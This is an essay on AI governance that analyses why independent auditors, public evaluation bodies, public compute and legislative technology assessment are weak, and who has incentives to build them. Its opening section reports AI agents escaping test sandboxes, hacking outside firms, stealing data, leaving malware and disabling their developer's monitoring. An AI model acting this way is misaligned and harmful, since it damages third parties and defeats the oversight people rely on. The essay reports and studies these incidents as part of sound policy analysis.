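# Institutions that AI governance lacks, and who has a reason to build them

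## Four kinds of institution and the actors who could create them

AI governance covers the laws, standards, company rules and public offices that people use to try to steer how AI is developed and used. Much of it now concerns frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable AI models or ones close to them. People who propose ways to oversee these companies usually assume that outsiders can check their claims, test their models, run large experiments and explain the results to lawmakers. As of December 2026, the institutions that would do this work are weak or missing. A common view is that they will stay that way because nobody with the power to create them would gain from it. Whether that is right depends on what each institution would do, who could set it up and who would benefit.

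### What the public learns, and from whom

The public currently learns of most failures inside an AI company only if the company reports them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor gave a test system internet access by mistake. The models took data during one break-in and left malware behind in another, and nobody noticed either at the time. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that if either company had kept silent, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents or required their disclosure. Both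 authors advocate licensed private verifiers, so they have a stake in the argument.

The gap is somewhat narrower than they suggest. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German wiki site in the spring. Company officials knew and chose not to disclose it, and Reuters made it public. OpenAI later said the episode was not a security incident. Outsiders could find these cases because the agents had accessed other people's systems. They cannot find failures that stay inside the company, such as agents disabling its own monitoring, which OpenAI reported in the autumn.

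OpenAI now has a voluntary framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. The company published six reports alongside it in September and said they were not a full account. *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, in The Indian Express, quoted OpenAI's statement that the industry has no explicit standards for such disclosures, and noted that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had reported similar incidents months late.

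How much remains undisclosed is disputed. The California Attorney General alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. No court has tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the company had engaged constructively with the state and that every major AI lab had identified the same problem. The 80 events and the six reports may cover different kinds of incident. Even so, a state government with subpoena power says it cannot get a complete list.

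### Four functions

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information, including model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. Suppose a developer about to release a model claims in its safety report that its monitoring catches agents that try to leave the test environment. An auditor would choose its own sample of the raw monitoring logs and check whether the alerts fired when they should have. It would also confirm that the logs come from the model being released.

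A public evaluation body is a government office that tests the models itself and does not need to start from the company's claims. In the same week, its staff would run the unreleased model on a set of hacking problems, with the safeguards that make it refuse such requests switched off, and compare its score with the previous model's. A government office can also draw on knowledge that a private auditor rarely has. The US body, for example, works with the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies to design its tests.

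Public compute is computing power that governments or other funders pay for and allocate for public purposes. It matters to safety testing because some failures are rare, and a team that can afford only a few hundred runs will usually miss a fault that appears once in ten thousand. A week before a developer releases a new model, a university group could use public compute to repeat the developer's published safety test thousands of times on the previous model, so that it knows the test's error rate by release day. To test the new model before its release, the group would still need the developer's consent or a law requiring access.

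Legislative technology assessment is technical analysis by staff who work for a legislature rather than the executive or industry. A committee member might have a company's safety summary, a critic's letter that contradicts it, and a hearing in four days. Assessment staff would write a few pages on what the company's tests could and could not have detected and draft questions to bring out those limits, but they would not rule on the release.

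Each of the four produces information that somebody else has to act on, so none can stop a release by itself. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology and once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, makes this point about auditors and testers. She says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

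### What exists in December 2026

The closest thing to a frontier AI audit is an arrangement that OpenAI announced in November with four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised "deep access", including source code, training data and monitoring systems, as each evaluation requires.

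The published terms are more restrictive than that phrase suggests. Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Transluce may see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but these points come from the parties' own announcements. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack were also short of time. They had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they rated well below that of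 human researchers.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the public evaluation body closest to the leading developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its official name became NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". CAISI evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers. CDO Magazine reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release, in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

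CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI). It has no permanent head, and two former officials say the administration has asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center seems to have stopped publishing reports on how safely particular models perform. ABC News describes it as having stopped publishing its research, which is probably too broad, since NIST lists new guidance from the center on handling incidents during training and evaluation.

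New York has begun a state version. More than 80 scientists will test AI systems at a center at Binghamton University, using machines from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private funders. The center's main weakness, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, is that it can study only what companies disclose publicly. From 1 January 2027, the state's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the companies themselves will still have to notice the incidents.

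Empire AI is also a working example of public compute, but it is small compared with the industry its users would study. Investors put $366 billion of venture capital into California's AI industry in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a report that the Los Angeles Times cited in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That half is more than 360 times Empire AI's $500 million, though the comparison is rough because venture capital pays for much besides computing.

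The US Congress gets technical advice from two general-purpose bodies of its own, the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office. But it has relied on CAISI, an executive branch office, for advice on the safety of particular models. When CAISI's reports stopped appearing, members of Congress could only ask why.

| Institution | What it would do | Nearest thing in December 2026 | What that thing lacks |
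|---|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors | Check a developer's safety and security claims against non-public evidence | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Access and independence: OpenAI sets the terms and can withhold information |
| Public evaluation bodies | Test models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards | CAISI in the US; AISI in the UK | At CAISI, authority (agreements are voluntary), money ($10 million a year) and distance from the White House |
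| Public compute | Let researchers outside the companies test and experiment at scale | Empire AI in New York | Money on the industry's scale, and access to unreleased models |
| Legislative technology assessment | Help lawmakers judge technical claims | Congressional Research Service and Government Accountability Office | Access: no general right to a private developer's records; AI is one subject among many |

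Some analysts would start with the organisations that already exist. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?*, written after a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July, attributes the problem to weak cooperation among them and recommends common standards for reporting incidents and shared methods of evaluation. Common standards would make disclosures easier to compare, but would do less about failures that companies do not disclose. The shortages in the table are also mostly of access, authority and money, which cooperation among testers does not supply.

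### Who could create them

Frontier developers could act fastest, since they own the models and the records and can open them to outsiders by contract. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a body of their own modelled on FINRA, the private organisation through which American brokerage firms police themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Six companies have also signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with President Trump on AI controls and audits. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies would choose those auditors themselves.

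Investors, insurers and large customers can require an outside check before they invest, provide cover or buy. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments do the same by writing audit requirements into public procurement, above all for systems in health and defence. Insurers have held back so far. Freedman and Hadfield attribute this to the lack of any trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic risk, which means that insurers, who might demand audits, are waiting for audits to exist.

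The US executive branch already runs CAISI and could expand it or let it decline. In the autumn Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend a federal response, as TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. By early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether companies keep to the Accord.

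Legislatures can make an institution compulsory and give it a budget that outlasts one president. In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also proposed the FRONTIER Act, under which licensed private bodies called independent verification organisations would evaluate whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. OpenAI supports that bill. At the state level, the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* credits three states with preparing the ground for audits by law. States' motives can be mixed. California's attorney general sued the state's best-known AI company even though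 AI investment had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

China's government has authority over the main developers outside the United States, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It could create all four institutions at home, and American officials watch what it does, since CAISI's remit includes assessing Chinese models and the state of international competition. CAISI can do some of this work without Beijing's cooperation because DeepSeek and Z.ai have released models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. It has evaluated one such model from each company, but it does not have access to the companies' training records.

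Most other countries have no frontier developer to inspect. They can still pay for testing (as Britain does), pool their expertise through regional networks, or set conditions on the sale of AI systems in their markets.

### Terms for the argument about incentives

Economists and political scientists have names for the reasons actors like these might leave useful things undone. A *public good* is something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it. A street lamp lights the pavement for visitors as well as local taxpayers, and a published finding that a model can be tricked into helping with a cyberattack is useful to every company and government that reads it. *Free-riding* means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it, as when a flatmate uses the washing-up liquid but never buys any.

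In a *collective-action problem*, everyone would gain if everyone contributed, but each person or organization does better by not contributing. Anglers on a small lake would all have fish next year if they all caught less this summer, but one who cuts back alone mostly leaves more fish for the others. An AI developer may be in the same position if it delays a model for a long outside check while its rivals release theirs.

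*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. A familiar example is a taxi commission, made up largely of taxi owners, that refuses licences to new drivers. Shared staff, shared assumptions or dependence on the industry for information can be enough to cause capture, even without bribery.

A powerful actor has a *commitment problem* when it struggles to bind itself because it can later undo its promise. A parent who says "tell me the truth and I won't be angry" may mean it, but nothing holds the parent to it once the child has confessed. People have the same reason to doubt a testing office that a president creates by order, or audits that a company invites by contract. CAISI's director in April 2026 held the post for only days.

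## The case that no powerful actor has a reason to build them

In the strongest version of this argument, the companies and governments that could create the four institutions would bear most of the burden, while most of the benefit would go to people who have no power to create them. The institutions could therefore stay unbuilt even if nobody were wicked or short-sighted. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, made this point in *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an essay he wrote for Just Security while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. He argued that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, while those with the most interest have the least leverage.

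Companies gain from releasing more powerful models with few restrictions. Chesterman thinks the largest companies ask for regulation partly because they hope friendly rules will entrench them and raise their competitors' costs. Governments have the legal tools but worry that strict rules will drive developers abroad. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), he applied the same reasoning to users, who want safer products but individually have almost no influence over the companies that sell them.

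Chesterman traces the mismatch to a shift of power into private hands. Universities released most machine-learning models in 2014. In 2022, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. These figures show who has the expertise and the models, but Chesterman infers from the profit motive that companies have no interest in outside checks. That inference is weaker for an audit than for a ban or a limit on capabilities, since a company can pass an audit and still sell the product.

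*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the London think tank Chatham House, describes barriers in each place where action might start. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and has no reason to bind them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or to training processes. Regulators elsewhere lack the computing power, staff and legal authority to evaluate proprietary models. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while an industry estimate put worldwide capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion for 2026.

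Most of the Chatham House paper concerns international agreements, and the deadlock between Washington and Beijing explains the lack of a treaty better than it explains the lack of auditors within the United States. But the paper's account of regulators applies directly to domestic oversight. A government without technical staff depends on developers for the information it would use to judge how badly it needs such staff. Chesterman and the Chatham House team both think a crisis may be needed to break this pattern, a view that a later section examines.

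### An auditing body that everyone wants and nobody funds

Useful institutions can go unfunded even when every company would like them to exist. In an invented example, five developers can each pay 10 towards a shared auditing body. Each payment makes the audits better and the industry more trusted, which is worth 3 to each of the five, including the one that paid, or 15 in total. If all five pay, each receives 15 and ends up 5 ahead.

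If one developer holds back while the other four pay, it receives 3 from each payment, or 12 in total, and spends nothing. That is better than the 5 it would get by paying, so it holds back. The same reasoning applies to every developer, whatever the others do, because paying always costs 10 and returns only 3 to the payer. So nobody pays, and all five end up with 0 when they could each have had 5.

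| Other developers that pay | Result of paying | Result of holding back | Result of holding back with a penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0 | −8 |
| 1 | −4 | 3 | −5 |
| 2 | −1 | 6 | −2 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 4 |

Holding back is better by exactly 7 in every row, so any penalty above 7 on developers that hold back makes paying the better choice. With a penalty of 8, paying is better by 1 whatever the others do, so all five pay and nobody has to collect the penalty.

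The economist Mancur Olson gave the general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that rational members of a large group will not act in their common interest unless someone coerces them or offers them a separate benefit that only contributors receive. He called such benefits selective incentives. A trade union's insurance scheme is one, and a certificate that only audited developers may show to customers would be another.

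Olson made an exception for small groups, which matters here because there are few frontier developers. In a small group, one member may value the good enough to pay for all of it. In the example, that would happen if a developer gained more than 10 from its own payment. OpenAI's agreements with METR and the other research organisations could be a case of this. But OpenAI has bought a check carried out on its own terms, and the main benefit to OpenAI may be to its reputation, which would make the check closer to advertising than to a public good.

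People who cite free-riding often miss that all five developers in the example are better off with the penalty, so all five should want a law that would fine them. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act is consistent with this, as is its lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 for antitrust protection when competitors share information, which Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) described. Companies that agree among themselves to punish a rival for refusing an audit may be breaking competition law, so they need a government to impose the penalty or at least permit it.

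Whether the developers support the auditing body depends on how much it is worth to them. Suppose each payment were worth 1 to every developer and 10 to the public. Total benefits would still exceed the cost, but if all five developers paid, each would lose 5 overall. They would then have no collective-action problem to solve, and would oppose the auditing body and lobby against the law.

### Concentrated costs, and agencies built to be weak

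The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained why such lobbying often works. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) he sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or are spread over many. An audit law for frontier developers would place its costs on a handful of companies and spread its benefits over hundreds of millions of people. Each company has a strong reason to hire lobbyists and follow every amendment, while a single voter gains too little from one clause about access to monitoring logs to make reading it worthwhile.

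Wilson accepted that such laws sometimes pass. He called the process that produces them entrepreneurial politics, because it needs someone who can stir up an inattentive public, put the industry on the defensive and tie the law to widely shared values. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major state AI laws in California and Colorado, might try it for AI after they enter the US House of Representatives in January 2027.

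A law that passes can still produce a weak agency, and Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that American politics tends to produce them. Opponents who cannot stop a new agency bargain over its design, pushing for divided authority, slow procedures and many opportunities to appeal. Its supporters also weaken it, because they know their opponents may run the government in a few years. They write rigid instructions into the law to limit what those opponents could do with the agency, and the instructions later prevent it from adapting.

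The US workplace safety law of 1970 partly illustrates this. Congress gave enforcement to an agency in the Labor Department, research to an institute in a different department, and appeals to a separate commission. CAISI's weak position looks similar, but Moe's theory concerns deliberate bargains over structure, and CAISI's small budget can be explained by its youth and the fact that Congress has not yet put it into law. A better test of the theory will be whether any statute lets CAISI demand a model, how long it gives CAISI to test it, and who it allows to overrule the findings.

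Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, asked in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) why people with political power often fail to make bargains that would leave everyone better off. If an independent testing office were worth 100 to the public and cost the government and the companies 60, for example, the public could in principle pay them 70 and everyone would come out ahead. The economist Ronald Coase had shown that private parties can reach bargains like this when bargaining is easy and contracts can be enforced. Acemoglu's answer was that people who hold political power cannot make enforceable contracts, because no outside authority can force them to keep their word.

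If a president offers the companies an independent CAISI in return for their records, the companies know that he, or the next president, could put the office under political control and keep the records. They will hand over less, which makes the office less useful and gives the president less reason to create it. A statute helps, but a later Congress can repeal it. The government likewise cannot be sure that a company which opens its systems this year will do so next year. Acemoglu's later work with Simon Johnson adds a possible way out, through pressure from outside the government and the companies. In *Power and Progress*, which Chesterman reviews in *Silicon Sovereigns*, they argue that workers and citizens in early industrial societies shared in the gains from new machines because they organised and forced those in power to give ground.

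### A race with one winner

Competition between developers makes all of this harder. *Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of it. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that the outcome is safe, so a level of 0.6 leaves a 40% chance of disaster for everyone.

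A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and something in between if a rival wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call the gap between the payoffs for winning and for seeing a rival win "enmity". It ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's best safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team and enmity is 1, its best safety level is only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. At any higher level, the second team could overtake it by cutting its own precautions. If enmity is 0.5, the second team would rather lose to a careful rival than win recklessly, so the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%.

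In this model, nobody wants the disaster, but every team still cuts corners. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can increase the danger and, to their surprise, that the danger also rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A testing office that publishes capability scores may therefore push the leading company to hurry by showing how close behind the second is. An office that enforced a minimum level of safety would have the opposite effect, since no team could gain by going below it.

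The model has a single winner and a single finish line, and it leaves out customers, insurers and courts. Real companies release new AI systems every few months, sell to the same customers and suffer when those systems misbehave. The model therefore fits the last stretch of a race to a decisive technology better than it fits the market of 2026, and how much weight it deserves depends on how near one thinks that stretch is. The Chatham House paper argues that governments already behave as if it were near, because both Washington and Beijing see a possible lasting advantage for whichever reaches superintelligence first.

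### What each actor stands to gain and lose

An outside audit costs frontier developers money, takes time, and exposes trade secrets to people who may later work for a competitor. In return, a developer might gain customers' trust, a defence in court, and protection from a reckless rival whose accident would lead to regulation of everyone. The companies evidently weigh these differently. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), wants light federal regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its main opponent, Public First, supports stricter rules. Anthropic has supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First's ally, Public First Action, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

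Anthropic's spending is the clearest problem for the view that no powerful actor wants oversight. Chesterman's essay already includes the reply that a company with a large safety staff may favour rules its smaller competitors would struggle to meet. That may be part of the motive, but a powerful actor would still have a reason to build something.

Lobbying totals cannot settle which motive dominates. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than in the same months of 2025, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by POGO, a Washington watchdog. POGO puts their spending since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, half of it in 2026. Infobae found that the three companies' own filings add up to only $5.79 million for the quarter and attributed the difference to their accounting methods. Meta spent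 $5.9 million in the same months, more than any other big technology company, as Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). These totals show that the companies care about what Washington does, but not whether each one wants more or less oversight, and POGO notes that some favour more.

Investors usually gain from speed. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 election cycle, mainly to Republicans. An investor who plans to hold shares for many years has a reason to favor caution. In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, Leicht points out that the growth of nuclear power in the United States stalled after the Three Mile Island accident, and argues that anyone who wants lasting political support for AI should care a great deal about preventing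 disasters. But preventing a disaster benefits every investor in the industry, including those who backed a careless competitor, so Olson's problem applies to investors too.

The Trump administration gets growth, campaign donors and a lead over China from leaving companies alone, and it gets blamed if something goes badly wrong. The White House Accord protects it from some of that blame while requiring it to give up little. Trump called the voluntary document "morally binding", but it keeps to the administration's earlier position that companies should police themselves, as Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. The Accord is still a shift for the administration, because it endorses outside auditors and acknowledges that it may make sense to turn its recommendations into law. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dismissed outside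 assessments as "pseudoscience", and Trump himself had called fears of catastrophe a hoax. Eastland links the change to the approaching November elections, which suggests that the president's interest in auditing depends partly on how voters feel about AI.

China's government fits Chesterman's pattern badly at home, because it has the leverage and has used it. Between 2020 and 2023 it broke up technology companies, including Alibaba, and accepted losses of trillions of dollars in share value that Chesterman doubts Washington or Brussels would tolerate. A state laboratory that tests Chinese models would threaten nobody in Beijing. But an independent evaluator that could publish findings against the government's wishes would limit the party's power, and Acemoglu's problem is worst where no court or rival party can hold the government to a promise. Abroad, China would lose secrecy under inspections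 and would gain only if the United States accepted them too.

Smaller states have a strong interest in knowing what imported AI systems can do, but little leverage over the companies that build them. Many developing countries prioritize access to models, data and computing power, according to Chatham House. They are also mostly absent from international negotiations. According to Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns*, a United Nations advisory body examined some of the main international initiatives on AI and found that all the G7 countries belonged to every one, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none.

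Size is only part of the explanation, however. The EU's market is large enough for it to impose conditions, but France and Germany successfully pressed for weaker rules on the most general AI models because they feared for their own companies. The digital industry spent $175 million lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50% more than four years earlier. Britain has less leverage than the EU, yet it pays for a much larger testing office than the American one. This is a problem for the structural argument, because a country that mostly uses models built elsewhere found it worthwhile to pay for knowledge that also benefits others.

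Legislators lose campaign money if they offend the AI industry and votes if they seem to serve it. Until November 2026, people could only guess which loss legislators feared more.

### What the November elections showed

Early in the campaign, Leading the Future's spending seemed to be working. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the party primaries, including $21.3 million on one race in Manhattan. In that race, Leading the Future helped defeat Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written New York's AI safety law, although Public First spent more in his support. Other legislators could conclude that regulating AI might bring similar spending against them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, told reporters that the Leading the Future network had set out to intimidate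 lawmakers into leaving AI alone.

In the backlash that followed, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees protested, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the rest had gone to primaries or safe seats.

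The Democrats won both houses of Congress. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates had won, with two races still undecided, when NDTV Profit counted them for *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it backed candidates in safe seats. In its most conspicuous gamble, the group and its allies spent more than $4 million to defend Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

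Campaign spending did not reliably win candidates over to the funders' positions either. The network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails.

Polls are consistent with the election results. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Before the election, more than seven in ten told Quinnipiac University that they preferred candidates who back stricter AI guardrails, Eastland reported. According to a summary of exit polling in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote. That last figure is second-hand, and voters rarely weigh one issue as separately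 as such questions require.

The defeat of House Republicans who promoted AI is weak evidence that voters were punishing them for it. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had a record of promoting AI, but the number means little without the share of such members among the Republicans who kept their seats. A national swing would have removed some of them anyway. Prothom Alo's *Democrats take US Congress in sweeping midterm repudiation of Trump* reported that voters were angry about the war with Iran, the cost of living and Trump himself.

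The politics of data centres also differ from those of auditors. Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans oppose building a data centre in their own community. The noise and the demand for water and electricity affect people who live nearby and can attend a council meeting. Forty-three cities voted to restrict them in November. In Wilson's scheme, both sides of this fight have concentrated interests. A member of Congress can satisfy angry residents by blocking a data centre without considering CAISI's budget or who gets to read a developer's training records.

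The election did weaken one part of the argument, because legislators who expected the industry to punish them now have evidence that voters may punish them more. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear crossing voters on AI far more than they fear the industry's money, NDTV Profit reported. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said the new majority should make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority.

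Passing a law is still much harder than stopping one. A bill must pass both chambers and then get the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Leading the Future's spokesman has pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The industry can lose many elections and still have enough allies in office to block or dilute a bill.

### Rulers who expect to lose office

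Tom Ginsburg, a law professor at the University of Chicago, directly challenges the idea that the powerful never gain from limits. In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), he asked why politicians would create courts that can strike down their own laws. He argued that the courts serve as insurance, because politicians who think they may lose the next election want a place where they can challenge the winners. He compared three Asian democracies and found the pattern he expected. The constitutional court was strong in South Korea, where no party could count on winning, and developed slowly in Taiwan, where one party had long dominated.

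In an example with invented numbers, limits on its own power would do a ruling party 20 units of harm if it stays in office, and an unchecked rival would do it 30 if it loses. Limits bind whoever governs, and for simplicity the example assumes that a rival under limits does the party no harm. If the party thinks it has a 20% chance of losing office, its expected harm is 6 without limits (20% of 30) and 16 with them (80% of 20), so it should refuse them. At a 60% chance of losing, the figures are 18 and 8, and it should accept. The two are equal at 40%, where each is 12, and above that the party is better off with limits.

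Trump cannot run again, so he will leave office in January 2029, and his party may well lose the White House too after its defeat in 2026. A Republican might fear that an unchecked Democratic successor could use a pliable CAISI to hold up releases from companies whose owners had backed Republicans. Leicht warned before the midterms that no majority behind AI is permanent and that Democrats might return with "vengefully strict regulation on tech". An evaluation body with a fixed mandate and its own budget would protect those companies too, so their investors have a reason to want one while they still have allies in the White House.

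Democrats have the same incentive. They control Congress but not the presidency, so for two years they would lose almost nothing from limits on the executive, and after 2028 they might need protection themselves. If each party puts its chance of losing the next presidential election at about half, both are above the 40% threshold. The remaining obstacle is that limits would bind Trump first. A law that took effect in January 2029 would remove most of that obstacle.

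The calculation assumes that limits outlast the people who made them. Suppose the party expects a successor to scrap them half the time. Limits then save it only 15 on average when it loses office, so they benefit the party only if its chance of losing exceeds about 57%. This is Acemoglu's commitment problem, and it affects an AI testing office more than a court. A court needs judges and a constitution, while a testing office needs skilled staff, expensive computing and access to companies' systems every year. A hostile president can deprive the office of these without repealing anything.

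So the insurance theory weakens the structural case's premise that those with leverage have the least interest in being checked. That premise holds for an actor who expects to stay in power, which describes the Chinese Communist Party well but not an American party. The theory doesn't address free-riding among developers or the concentrated costs of an audit law.

Moe and Ginsburg both start from politicians' uncertainty about who will govern next, but they reach different institutions. Politicians who fear their successors may create a strong body that neither side controls, as Ginsburg found in South Korea, because they want somewhere to appeal once they lose power. Or, as Moe argues, they may constrain an agency with rules so that the other side can't use it to undo a policy they have just won. The kind of bargain the parties strike over CAISI may depend on whether they come to see testing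 as a service both will need or as one side's policy on AI.

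## The case that companies will pay for independent checks

The structural argument treats an outside check mainly as a burden on the company that undergoes it. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks frontier developers can come to want one, for much the same reason that appliance makers pay a laboratory to test their kettles. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank that wants audits of frontier developers to become effective and universal. AVERI plans some pilot audits but does not aim to be an auditor. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage argues that people can support auditing whether they see AI as an ordinary technology, like electricity, or as an unusually dangerous one.

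The people who make this case are closely connected. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, both advise AVERI. So does Bri Treece of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed private verifiers and helps to fund AVERI. Another funder, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI systems and would benefit if audits became routine. No donor supplies most of AVERI's money, and shared funders don't make an argument wrong. But Brundage, Hadfield, Ball and Fathom are close to being one school of thought, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent sources.

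### Why a developer would want a check

A hospital buying an AI model usually cannot tell whether the developer's safety claims are true. Brundage and colleagues argue that this hurts careful developers, because a careless rival can make the same claims while spending less. Suppose a careful developer spends 20 per customer on safeguards and a careless one spends 5. The hospital would pay 40 extra for safeguards it could trust. Since it can't tell the two developers apart, it offers both the same price, and the careful developer earns 15 less on the sale than the careless one.

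If an audit costs the careful developer 4 per customer and convinces the hospital, the developer can charge up to 40 more, which leaves it 21 ahead of its rival instead of 15 behind. The careless developer must then improve or lose the customers who care about safety. This calculation works for hospitals, banks and government departments, whose lawyers and procurement staff would read an audit report, but less well for the millions of people who use a chatbot at home.

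Companies already pay for independent checks on product safety. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, certifies products against safety standards, and its mark appears on 22 billion of them a year. Brundage and colleagues use it to show that firms will pay for certification if buyers avoid uncertified goods. They also acknowledge that legal requirements helped independent testing to spread, so its growth does not show how much customer demand alone would have achieved.

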